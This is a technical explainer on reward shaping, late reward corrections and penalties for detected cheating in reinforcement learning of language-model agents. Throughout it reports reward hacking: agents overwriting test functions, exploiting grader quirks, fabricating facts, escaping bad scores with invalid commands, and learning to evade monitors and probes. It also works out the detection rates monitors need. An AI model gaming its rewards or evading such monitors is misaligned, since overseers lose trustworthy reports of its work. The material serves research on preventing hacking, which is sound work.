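$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

This is the error of a learner that never receives extra rewards but whose estimates are all higher by $\Phi$. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this learner and one that receives the extra rewards make identical updates if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, because $\Phi(s)$ raises the estimates of all the actions in a state equally, and the usual ways of choosing depend only on the differences between those estimates.

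Giving a reward and later taking it back therefore amounts to changing the learner's starting guess, which can still matter a great deal. In the earlier chain of ten states, the first state's estimate needed about 97 episodes to get halfway. A potential of 1 in every state is the same as starting all the estimates at 1, which is already the right value. A poor guess can do just as much harm, and Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that a learner whose estimates start too low may need a time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal at all. His equivalence is exact when the learner keeps its estimates in a table, and he leaves open whether shaping offers something extra when states vary continuously.

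Learners that use whole-episode returns get even less from a properly cancelled reward. From any step $t$ onwards, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the agent does, provided the potential is zero at the end. This sum is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect the advantage. Under GRPO without discounting, all the answers to a prompt start from the same state and get the same total extra reward, which subtracting the group's mean removes.

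People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoyed gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. Someone who has to hand back a bonus may well feel worse than someone who never got one. In the update formulas used to train agents, a reward of −1 weighs exactly as much as a reward of +1, and there is no term for what the agent used to have, so there is no similar reason to expect a revocable reward to motivate an agent more strongly. A language model might have absorbed human attitudes to loss from its training text, but it could act on them only if it saw its rewards.

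A designer who wants losses to count for more has to make them larger, and this changes the best policy. Suppose reaching a milestone gives a reward of 1 and losing it gives a reward of −2, with no discounting. An agent that would lose the milestone more than half the time should avoid reaching it.

### Progress rewards for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually learn from whole-episode returns, so extra rewards that met all the theorem's conditions would teach them nothing new. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use rewards that do not meet those conditions, and they do not claim that the best policy stays the same.

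One method splits each task into conditions and records which ones depend on which. A shopping agent, for example, might have to buy a lotion of a given size and scent below a given price. Size and scent depend on the product type, but price does not. After each episode, a second language model, the annotator, reads the record and notes which conditions each step established, broke or repaired. A fixed formula then turns these notes into rewards using a potential, which is the share of conditions established. A condition counts for only 37% if something it directly depends on is broken, and for 14% if the break is two links away. If the agent has met all four conditions and then picks a body wash instead, the potential falls from 1 to 0.43, with the price condition still counting in full. Going back to the lotion returns the potential to 1.

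Each step's reward is the change in potential, limited in most runs to at most 0.3 in either direction so that it stays comparable in size to the reward for finishing the task. The limit creates a loophole. Chen and colleagues describe a chain of three conditions, all established, in which the agent breaks the first and then restores it in two steps:

| Step | Potential afterwards | Change | Reward with the limit |
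|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.30 |
| Repair the break | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Establish the condition again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.30 |

The agent ends where it began but with 0.3 more reward. This happens when it loses progress in one large step and regains it in several. In one recorded episode, a shopping agent left the page of a suitable lamp and later returned to it. Leaving lowered the potential from 1 to 0.5 and returning raised it back to 1, each in a single step, so the agent lost 0.3 and then regained it.

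The agents did not learn to use the loophole much. Chen and colleagues checked 57,600 episodes from three training runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Between 1.2% and 1.5% of episodes contained a break followed by a repair. The share was 0.6–0.7% at the start of training, peaked at 1.6–2.3% and ended at 1.0–1.6%. On average, the limit removed slightly more reward than it added. These runs lasted only 150 updates, and a longer run or a more capable model would have a better chance of finding the loophole.

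The limit may also simply lower the success rate. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the small model succeeded on 63.0% of tasks with the limit of 0.3, 67.7% without it and 65.9% with the ordinary training method. Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the same tasks they used for their reported results, so the ranking is only suggestive.

The rewards also depart from the theorem in their discounting. Chen and colleagues use the plain change in potential as the reward but apply a discount factor of 0.95 when they compare actions taken from the same state. If an agent loses some progress ten steps after gaining it, the discounted penalty therefore cancels only about 60% of the original reward.

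They also let the agent keep its potential at the end of the episode. This gives a failed attempt credit for what it achieved, but it can make finishing the task unnecessary. On a task that required searching for facts and then answering a question, an agent trained with the progress rewards ended up searching three times on every question and never answering, because it could keep most of its potential without doing so. It scored zero. Chen and colleagues added a reward for giving a supported answer and penalties for giving an unsupported one or none. With these additions, the agent answered 41.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training. With the answer rewards alone, it stopped searching and scored 24.6%.

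In one set of WebShop runs, Chen and colleagues took back the progress rewards on the last step, so that these rewards added nothing to an episode's discounted total. They started from agents that had already trained on the task and compared them with agents that simply trained for longer. The progress rewards raised success by 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and brought no detectable gain for the small one. Theory predicts little or no gain here. The larger model may have gained because the annotator can give different potentials to two attempts that have reached the same state, so the progress rewards do not cancel completely.

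The method's best result was on ALFWorld, where the small model reached 96.9% success, compared with 86.9% after ordinary training of the same length. The larger model reached 98.6% with the method and 98.1% with ordinary training. Each comparison uses a single training run per method.

### How much to take back, and whether to take back at all

An error can take away the agent's credit for the broken condition alone, for everything that depends on it, or for everything that came after it. Chen and colleagues compared several versions on ALFWorld with the small model. Success was 90.2% when an error removed credit only for the broken condition and 84.2% when it also removed credit for every condition that depended on it. Partial reductions did better, at 91.4% for the standard setting and 94.3% for a milder one. Removing credit for dependent work may lower success because it wastes useful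 information or because it punishes the agent too heavily for the annotator's mistakes, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. On WebShop, treating all later progress as dependent on earlier steps cut success from 63.2% to 49.0%.

The annotator's mistakes are a concern because losses are harder to detect than gains. When the annotator labelled 1,000 failed episodes twice, its agreement with itself was 0.84 for conditions established, 0.68 for conditions broken and 0.59 for repairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the annotator misses a break, the agent keeps a reward it should have lost, but it cannot earn that reward again because a condition that still counts as established gives no further reward.

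An earlier ALFWorld experiment by Chen and colleagues tested the effect of not taking rewards back. It read milestones from the game state instead of using the annotator. One agent received only the positive rewards for progress, one received only the penalties for lost progress, and one received both. The agent with only positive rewards went from 8.6 rewarded steps per episode in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while its success rate fell from 17% to 14%. Like the bicycle agent, it got better at collecting progress rewards without getting better at the task. The agent with only penalties stayed at about 3% success and made little progress, because progress earned it nothing and exposed it to penalties.

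The agent that received both gains and losses avoided both failures, although Chen and colleagues give no success rate for it. They treat the comparison as a reason to keep both, but caution that it does not show their capped rewards are safe from exploitation.

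## Rewards corrected after the agent has been trained on them

If the trainer withdraws a reward before the episode ends, the policy can end up exactly as it would have been without that reward. This is no longer possible once an update has used the reward. Any correction then applies to a policy that the original reward has already changed and that other updates have usually changed further.

### Why scores arrive late

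Grading a model's work can take longer than producing it. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes training in which a second language model graded answers against lists of criteria. Each training step took about 115 seconds: 40 for writing the answers, 60 for grading them and 15 for the update. Slow tests cause similar delays. In *RollPacker* (2025), grading took up nearly 22% of total training time because some programs ran for a long time before scoring zero.

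Graders can save time by starting on finished answers while the model is still writing others. In the first example, this would cut the step to 75 seconds, and a smaller judge that needed 18 seconds would cut it to 55. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a judge lengthened a step by 79.9%. Overlapping its work with the writing reduced the increase to 43.5%, and also switching to a faster judge reduced it to 7.7%. The update still has to wait until the judge has scored the whole batch, as *StageBreaker* (2026) points out for models that generate video.

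Overlapping scoring with other work is not enough when a score takes longer than a whole training step. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) lists code tests that finish several updates late, groups of large judges that run far more slowly than a small one, and people who review difficult cases after the policy has been updated. The coding agent's reviewer takes a week.

### Five ways to handle a late score

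Suppose that a small judge scores each of the coding agent's episodes at once and a better score arrives 25 updates later.

The trainer can wait for the better score before training on an episode. If it stops all training until each better score arrives, training takes about 26 times as long. It can instead train on other episodes in the meantime, but by the time it uses the delayed episode, the policy that produced it is 25 updates old.

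The trainer can ignore the late score and rely on the quick one. The quick judge's errors then go uncorrected, but the harm may be small. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a dozen judges. Models trained with two low-cost choices of judge scored on average 1 to 3 points below those trained with the best judge in each setting, and grading cost about 99% less than with the expensive models that scored the final results. However, the gap reached 6.2 points in one setting, and training with a very weak judge left the smallest model well below where it had started.

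The trainer can also discard the whole episode, but late episodes are not a random sample. The slow programs in *RollPacker* were failures, so discarding them would remove mostly failures, and an agent could escape a bad score by writing code that never finishes. Cursor's Composer learned to escape bad scores in a similar way, with invalid commands. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) warns that discarding the oldest episodes tends to remove the harder problems, which take longer to answer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise used in training that language model. The trainer ignores the outdated beginning of a long episode and discards the episode only if too little recent text remains.

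Another choice is to train on the quick score now as a provisional reward and correct it later. This wastes neither time nor information. But until the correction, the agent acts on a reward that may be wrong, and any mistake shapes the policy that produces later episodes.

Finally, the trainer can go back to a copy of the model saved before the wrong reward and train again with the right one. Only this option removes the mistake's influence completely, but it requires repeating every update made since the copy was saved, along with the episodes used for those updates. If every score arrived 25 updates late, going back for each score would be slower than waiting for it. Going back makes more sense for a rare and serious fault, such as a test suite that has accepted a hack for thousands of updates.

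### Why a late correction does not undo an update

Take a policy with two actions and one parameter $\theta$. It chooses the first action with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

and starts at $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. For this policy, the direction that makes the first action more likely has size $1 - p$. With a learning rate of 1, an episode in which the agent chose that action and earned a reward $r$ therefore changes $\theta$ by $r(1-p)$.

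The agent chooses the first action and gets a provisional reward of +1, which raises the parameter $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5 and the probability $p$ of choosing that action from 0.5 to 0.62. The true score turns out to be −1, so the trainer applies a correction of −2. Because $1 - p$ is now only 0.38, the correction lowers $\theta$ by 0.76, to −0.26, and $p$ falls to 0.44. If the trainer had used the true reward of −1 from the start, $\theta$ would have gone to −0.5 and $p$ to 0.38.

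The rewards add up correctly, since 1 − 2 = −1, but the policy does not end up where it should. The first reward made the action more likely, and a penalty changes $\theta$ less when the action is more likely.

Reweighting closes part of the gap. The episode dates from a time when the policy chose this action half the time, and now it would choose it 62% of the time. The action is therefore underrepresented in the old data, and the trainer can make up for that by multiplying the correction by the ratio of the two probabilities:

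$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a)} = \frac{0.62}{0.5} \approx 1.24$$

With this technique, called importance sampling, the correction becomes −2.49, $\theta$ falls to −0.44, and the probability ends at 0.39, which closes about three quarters of the gap. The rest of the gap remains because a reward changes this policy most, on average, when $p$ is 0.5, and the correction comes when $p$ is 0.62.

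An undeserved penalty has the opposite problem. If the provisional reward is −1 and the true one is +1, the correction overshoots.

| | Provisional +1, true −1 | Provisional −1, true +1 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward from the start | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Provisional reward only | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Provisional reward, then correction | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Provisional reward, then reweighted correction | 0.39 | 0.61 |

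In this example, the trainer could undo the first update exactly by recording how much it changed $\theta$ and subtracting that amount. This works only because nothing else happened in between. In real training, subtracting an old update would leave in place all the later updates that resulted from the changed policy.

Delay also weakens the correction if the mistake keeps earning rewards. Suppose the wrong reward has pushed the probability to 0.99 by the time the first correction arrives. A correction of −2 then lowers $\theta$ by only 0.02, or 0.04 with reweighting, so the probability stays at about 0.99.

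### Retroactive Advantage Correction

Raj's method, Retroactive Advantage Correction, handles late scores as they come in. It works as follows.

1. Each episode gets a quick score, and the trainer uses it in the next update as usual.
2. The episode joins a queue, along with the probability that the policy gave each action at the time, until its slow score arrives.
3. When the slow score arrives, $\Delta$ updates later, the trainer subtracts the quick score from it. This difference is the residual, which is the part of the reward still missing from training.
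4. The trainer multiplies the residual by an age weight, which shrinks slightly with delay, and by the probability ratio, capped at 1.
5. It adds the result to the advantage in the next update. Past updates stay as they are.

The full correction is

$$\delta = \alpha\, w(\Delta)\, \min(1, \rho)\,\big(r_{\text{slow}} - r_{\text{quick}}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is an overall gain, normally 1, and $w(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta/1000}$. After 25 updates the age weight is 0.975, so a residual of −2 becomes −1.95. With several slow scorers, such as a test suite and a panel of judges, each has its own corrections.

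The cap prevents a single old episode from having a huge effect. Without it, an action that had become ten times as likely would get ten times the correction. But the cap only changes ratios above 1. In the two-action example, it leaves a ratio of 0.76 alone after an undeserved penalty, so the method repairs most of the overshoot. After an undeserved reward, it cuts a ratio of 1.24 to 1, so the probability still ends at 0.44. The cap therefore does the most harm in reward hacking, which produces undeserved rewards.

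Raj proves that the corrections add up to the full missing reward, on average, under three conditions. First, the weights must add up to 1 over all possible delays. Part of the reward stays missing if a score never arrives, or if an age weight is below 1 and the gain does not offset it. In a simulation in which the weights added up to 0.85, exactly 15% was missing. Second, for a given action, the capped ratio must be independent of the residual. Third, the capped ratio must average 1, which is exactly true only if the policy has not changed. If an action's probability changes from 0.5 to 0.62, the ratio averages 0.88.

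Even when all three conditions hold, the proof covers only the total reward that training receives, and training can still produce the wrong policy. The two-action agent received exactly −2 in corrections, but its policy ended at 0.44 instead of 0.38.

Raj tested the method on a small decision problem with three states and two actions, whose best policy can be calculated. The quick score was the true reward plus random noise. Two slow scorers returned the true reward after 5, 20 or 50 updates (25 on average). The bias in the table is the distance between the resulting policy and the best one.

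| Method | Bias | Reduction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick score only | 0.045 | – | 1× |
| Wait for the slow scores | 0.0017 | 27.1 times | 26× |
| Retroactive Advantage Correction | 0.0009 | 47.9 times | 1× |

The result supports the claim that the method can match the accuracy of waiting in a small fraction of the time. It doesn't show that correcting is more accurate than waiting, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two reductions overlap heavily (21 to 151 for the method, 20 to 99 for waiting). Without the age weight, the method's reduction was 27.1 times, the same as for waiting. The whole advantage over waiting therefore came from the age weight, which slightly shrinks late corrections and, by Raj's proof, should add bias.

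The test also left out the main difficulty, which is that the policy can change between producing an episode and receiving its correction. In the test the policy was the same both times, so the ratio was always 1 and a shift like the one from 0.5 to 0.62 could not occur. The gains also shrank on larger problems, from an average of 17.9 times across five problems with three states and two actions to 4.65 times with 20 states and eight actions.

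Raj did not test the method in full training of a language model. In the closest test, a quick untrained scorer and a slow trained one scored 500 responses from a fixed model. When every slow score arrived five steps late, the corrections cut the error in the advantages by a factor of 1.38. With variable delays, the error barely changed (factors of 0.96 and 1.02). One possible reason is that the test added each correction to the advantage of whichever response came up when the slow score arrived, instead of the response that had been scored.

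### What asynchronous training shows about old data

There is much more evidence on the closely related problem of learning from episodes that an older version of the policy produced. Many developers now accept old data to train faster. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating episodes while others update the model, so an episode may be several updates old when the trainer uses it. This number of updates is called the lag.

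Asynchronous training saves a lot of time. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured 237 seconds per step for asynchronous training on mathematics with tools, compared with 411 when each stage waited for the previous one. In *RLAX* (2025), raising the limit on lag from 16 updates to 32 cut the average step from 75 seconds to 45. *GLM-5* (2026) describes fully asynchronous training of a large model on coding and search tasks.

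Training on old data also does harm. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with lags of up to eight updates, larger lags slowed early learning. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), uncorrected runs with two standard methods collapsed after 429 and 424 updates when the lag was high.

A training run tolerates less lag when its policy is changing faster. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how often the generating machines received the newest model. Doubling the interval between updates roughly halved the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. Lowering the learning rate while staying above that limit only postponed the collapse. In the two-action example, a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of lag. At a learning rate of 0.1, the late correction takes the probability to 0.4881, while the true reward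 would have taken it to 0.4875. That gap is almost a hundred times smaller than at a learning rate of 1.

Reweighting also works in real training. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and kept the copy that generated the text frozen for 96 updates. Without reweighting, accuracy peaked at 73 to 74% and then fell to between 10% and 28% in all three runs. With reweighting, using probability ratios capped at 2, it ended at 76 to 79%. An earlier version of the experiment had calculated the old probabilities with the current model, so the ratio was always 1 and its limits never took effect, although the logs looked normal. The same mistake can happen when episodes wait in a queue for late scores, so the original probabilities have to be stored when the model generates the text.

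*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to penalties on tokens that the current policy has already made much less likely. Late penalties can easily fall on such tokens, because the agent may have abandoned the behaviour before the reviewer reports it. The penalty can be reduced by multiplying it by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. If the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, the ratio is 0.02.

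In longer episodes, reweighting single actions is not enough. A coding agent's edit at step six depends on the files left by steps one to five, and a newer policy might never have produced those files. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the remaining error can grow with the square of the drift summed over the episode. Its method compares the old and new probabilities across each episode and discards episodes that have drifted too far on average. With data about four updates old, a small model trained stably for 6,000 updates, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Without the filter, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, so a short test would not have shown the difference.

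The advantage can also go out of date. If the old policy made a good edit at step three and then ruined the project, the low score counts against the edit, although the new policy might have finished the job well. The COPC study corrected for both this and the changed probabilities, and reached 44.6% accuracy on search questions, compared with 40.8% when it corrected only the probabilities. Its results on a mathematics test were about as good at a lag of 64 updates as at eight. A reviewer's late verdict has the same weakness, because it also reflects what the old policy did after the step in question.

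These experiments used old episodes with correct scores. They show that reweighting can make late training data usable, but none trained a model on a wrong reward and then corrected the reward.

### How much do wrong scores matter?

The case for correcting late depends on how much harm an uncorrected score does. If a grader randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 0.7. This should slow learning without changing its direction, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

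Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and sometimes inverted the test results for all the answers to a problem at once, which reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal size and keeps the correct sign. Final scores stayed within 1 point of those from correct grading at inversion rates up to 20%, fell about 2 points short at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40% and above. The 95% confidence interval at 20% included a loss of 2.9 points.

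At a rate of 10%, errors in single answers reduced performance by 3.6 to 4.6 points, compared with less than 1 for errors that affected whole groups. GRPO's normalisation probably explains the difference. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, inverting every score leaves them equal and the model learns nothing, but inverting one score makes that answer look like the only success, with an advantage of 2.65.

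In these experiments the errors were random and changed from one attempt to the next, whereas a real judge tends to make the same mistake every time, so the agent can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether errors are random or consistent matters more than how often they occur. In one experiment, a grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the grader made this mistake only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Other flaws do no harm because the agent cannot trigger them. Incomplete tests on a set of programming problems raised training scores by more than 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems.

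Small random errors in a provisional score may therefore not be worth correcting. Errors that the agent can trigger need correcting quickly, because the agent may soon choose the exploit almost every time, and a correction then has little effect. The review also describes an experiment in which a trusted grader took over from the faulty one at regular intervals. When the faulty grader had only held back the model's progress, stepping in every ten updates was enough. To prevent a complete collapse, the trusted grader had to step in every second update, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. The trusted grader scored new answers and did not revise past rewards, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how often late corrections would have to arrive.

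The trainer also needs to know which scores are wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that ordinary training does not, in general, provide enough information to detect wrongly accepted answers. They therefore add a correction based on audits, which are extra checks of whether answers are correct. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the faulty grader's rewards, it makes wrongly accepted answers less likely and correct answers more likely. In experiments on simple decision problems and with a language model, auditing only some of the answers was enough to produce both effects.

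## Rewards withheld or reversed when cheating is detected

A trainer can also take rewards back to discourage cheating. This works only if the agent earns less on average by hacking than by doing the work. Suppose that a hack earns $g$ if nobody notices it and honest work earns $h$ on average. A monitor, meaning a separate model or classifier that looks for cheating, detects a hack with probability $d$. The trainer then withholds the reward and also subtracts a penalty $P$. Hacking pays when

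$$(1-d)\,g - dP > h$$

so the monitor has to catch more than a fraction $(g-h)/(g+P)$ of hacks to make honest work the better option.

A programming task might give 3.5 points to any answer that passes the tests, even by cheating, while honest answers average 1.25 points because most of them fail. If the trainer only withholds the reward from detected hacks, the monitor has to catch more than 64% of all hacks to make hacking earn less on average than honest answers. Adding a penalty of 3.5 points lowers this threshold to 32%. A human reviewer who reads one change in ten and catches every hack in those changes would need a penalty above 19 points to deter hacking.

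Cheating becomes easier to deter as the agent gets better at the task. If honest answers averaged 2.5 points, withholding the reward would be enough at a detection rate of 29%. When the agent cannot solve a problem, honest work earns nothing, so withholding the reward deters hacking only if the monitor catches every hack. A penalty of 3.5 points deters hacking on such problems if the monitor catches more than half.

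The odds of getting caught can affect a trained agent's behaviour without the agent weighing them as people do. Each unnoticed hack makes hacking more likely and each penalised one makes it less likely, and the inequality shows which effect is larger on average. A penalty therefore acts only on hacks that the agent tries during training.

### Penalties and screening

In screening, a trainer leaves a flagged episode out of the training batch instead of subtracting reward from it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that developers teaching a language model to work at the command line excluded confirmed hacks from training and could flag suspicious cases for review. They also blocked access to existing solutions and used the hacks they detected to improve the blocks.

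When a monitor screens out a hack, the agent earns nothing for it but also learns nothing from it, and the hacks that the monitor misses still earn their full reward. Wong and colleagues compared screening with penalties in the programming exercises that a model could pass by replacing the test function. Passing earned 3 points and writing valid Python earned 0.5. The table shows the advantage that GRPO's formula assigns to a single hack among 16 answers to a problem.

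| What happens to the hack | 3 of the other 15 answers are correct | All 15 others fail |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses it | +1.73 | +3.87 |
| Flagged, 3 points deducted | −0.48 | 0 |
| Flagged, 6 points deducted | −2.32 | −3.87 |
| Flagged and screened out | 0 | 0 |

Under screening, the only hacks that affect the policy are the ones the monitor misses, and each of them makes hacking more likely. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks cuts this effect to a tenth, but training still favors hacking. Adding a penalty for detected hacks can reverse this. When three other answers are correct, a deduction of 3 points makes training discourage hacking on average if the monitor catches more than 78% of hacks, and a deduction of 6 points does so above 43%.

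Screening out a hack also spares it the penalty that an honest failure receives. In the group with three correct answers, removing the hack leaves each failing answer with an advantage of −0.5, while the hack gets no advantage value. Cursor's Composer benefited from its invalid commands in the same way.

On problems that the model cannot solve, deducting 3 points from a hack has no more effect than screening. The hack then scores 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, so all 16 answers tie and the model learns nothing from them. Any larger deduction, whatever its size, gives the hack an advantage of −3.87, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. With a larger deduction, hacking becomes less common if the monitor catches more than half of the hacks.

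Screening can fail even when detection is perfect. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every hack, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function and failed the real tests, so answers that replaced the function but solved the problem stayed in the batch and received full reward. Training therefore kept reinforcing the habit of replacing the tests. When the model met a problem it couldn't solve, this habit produced a hack, and screening did nothing to discourage it.

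### How strong the penalty has to be

Wong and colleagues subtracted the penalty from a reward that they still paid, so a flagged hack with a 3-point penalty kept 0.5 points. Honest answers also lost points when the monitor flagged them by mistake. Suppose that the model solves a fraction $s$ of problems honestly, the monitor flags a fraction $f$ of honest answers, and the penalty is $w$ times the 3-point reward for passing. An honest answer then earns $0.5 + 3s - 3wf$ on average and a hack earns $3.5 - 3wd$. Honest work earns more when

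$$w\,(d - f) > 1 - s$$

The size of the penalty times the monitor's ability to tell hacks from honest answers must exceed the fraction of problems that the model fails. When hacking broke out, the model was solving about 35% of problems, so this product had to exceed about 0.65.

A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers has $d - f = 0.8$. With a 3-point penalty, a hack then earns 0.8 points on average and an honest answer earns 1.25. With a 1.5-point penalty, hacking would be more rewarding even under a perfect monitor, since a hack would earn 2 points and an honest answer 1.55.

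The researchers tried two kinds of real monitor. One was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged each answer using a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. They had trained the probe on examples of deception and similar behaviour from other tasks. They measured both monitors on sample answers before using them in training. The last column of the table shows the penalty the inequality requires, as a multiple of the reward for passing.

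| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 5.3 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.6 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 1.3 |
| Language-model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.0 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.6 |

By this rough calculation, a 3-point penalty (a multiple of 1) should fail with the standard probe and about break even with the judge. In the experiments, most runs with either monitor still ended in hacking. Compared with before training, models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did worse than models trained on a version of the task without the loophole.

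### What happened as the penalty grew

Wong and colleagues then varied how the monitor affected the reward. They used a graded penalty that grew with the monitor's score, a fixed penalty for every answer above a threshold, or screening. They set the full penalty at half, one or two times the reward for passing, and moved the threshold so that the monitor flagged more or fewer answers. They measured the strength of the signal as the average penalty over the first 20 updates divided by the rest of the reward.

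Stronger signals were associated with less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. Small penalties and strict thresholds did not reduce hacking, which fits the inequality. A half-size penalty cannot outweigh the reward from the hack at that success rate, and a monitor that catches 13% of hacks would need a penalty of about 16 points.

The strongest setting, a graded penalty of up to twice the reward for passing, failed differently. In 40% of runs the model degenerated, meaning it stopped solving problems and gave only wrong answers. A graded penalty lowers the reward for nearly every answer, including honest ones. From the start of training, the average deduction at this setting was close to the reward for passing, so the monitor's score mattered about as much as whether the code worked. Degeneration was rare elsewhere, with 12 cases in the study's 670 training runs.

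Training against a monitor can also teach a model to avoid detection. This risk was greater when the signal was stronger, and screening reduced it for probes.

The simulated monitors helped to separate a monitor's accuracy from the kind of mistakes it makes. Wong and colleagues created them by flipping some of the true labels at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The team attributed this to the randomness of the errors, which left the model no pattern to learn. Gupta and Joshi's finding about consistent errors in graders supports this explanation.

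Some of the difference for the probe probably has a simpler cause, which is that it missed many hacks. Accuracy counts both hacks and honest answers, but deterrence depends on how many hacks the monitor catches. The standard probe was right 76% of the time but caught only half of the hacks, fewer than a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy. The judge is a fairer comparison because it caught about as many hacks as that simulated monitor. It also flagged far fewer honest answers, yet it did no better in training.

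Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each judged about 85% of the sample answers correctly, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained with Qwen3 solved 12.7%. A probe trained on examples of this particular hack from three earlier runs suppressed hacking even in runs with new random seeds, but the researchers had to let the model learn the hack before they could build the probe.

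They then applied what they had learned to two other tasks, using easier problems, looser thresholds, more capable judges and, for probes, screening instead of penalties. In one, a medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis, and the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a real physician's answer but 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. With the improved monitors, agreement with wrong patients fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance dropped by 1.2 points with the probe and did not change with the judge.

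In the biography task, where the model made up facts to seem detailed, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in tests before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. A detection rate measured in advance can therefore greatly overestimate $d$. Wong and colleagues recommend using monitoring alongside careful task design, not in place of it.

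### Checking a sample of the answers

Monitors make mistakes. Audits like the one Moya and colleagues use are more reliable, but they usually take too much work to apply to every answer. Moya and colleagues also prove that test results alone cannot expose hacks.

Suppose the tests accept two answers, A and B, and give each a reward of 1. Whether both answers are correct or B is a hack, the agent writes the same answers, earns the same rewards and goes through the same updates. A detector that uses only the training record must therefore flag cheating equally often in both cases, so it either raises false alarms when both answers are correct or misses the hack when B is one.

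Knowing that hacks exist doesn't tell a trainer whether A or B is the hack. Adjusting the updates to make B less common removes a hack if B is the hack, but removes a correct answer if A is. More results from the same tests cannot settle which is the case.

The proof covers only methods that learn about correctness from the tests alone. A monitor that reads the code can use outside knowledge, such as that replacing a test function is not a valid way to solve a problem. The monitors in Wong and colleagues' experiments could therefore provide useful information beyond the tests, even though they often failed.

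Ordinary training can raise the reward while making the answers worse. In the simplest case, the agent chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one answer that the tests reject, with a separate parameter for each. If $p_G$ is the probability of the correct answer and $p_H$ that of the hack, the logarithm of their ratio, $\log(p_H/p_G)$, changes at the rate

$$(1 - p_G - p_H)\,(p_H - p_G)$$

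Whichever kind of accepted answer starts out more common, correct or hacked, grows relative to the other. In a real network, the outcome also depends on how many parameters the two behaviours share. Moya and colleagues simulated learners that began with two thirds of their answers accepted. Correctness rose throughout the run when 10% of the accepted answers were initially hacks, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

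Their correction works in four steps:

1. The trainer audits some of the accepted answers.
2. It works out the change in the policy's parameters that would make the audited hacks less likely.
3. It removes the part of that change that would affect how many answers the tests accept.
4. It adds what remains to the ordinary update.

In symbols, the parameters move in the direction

$$g_R - \lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

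where $g_R$ is the ordinary update, which raises the fraction of answers that the tests accept, and $\nabla p_H$ is the direction that makes hacks more likely. $P_\perp$ performs step three, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The accepted answers consist of correct answers and hacks, and step three leaves their total growing as fast as before. Any reduction in hacks therefore goes to correct answers. The correction is strong enough to make hacks less common when

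$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp \nabla p_H \rVert^2 > \nabla p_H \cdot g_R$$

The guarantee assumes that the tests never reject a correct answer and that the audits cover all the hacks the agent produces. Partial audits can still work if the hacks they find resemble the ones they miss.

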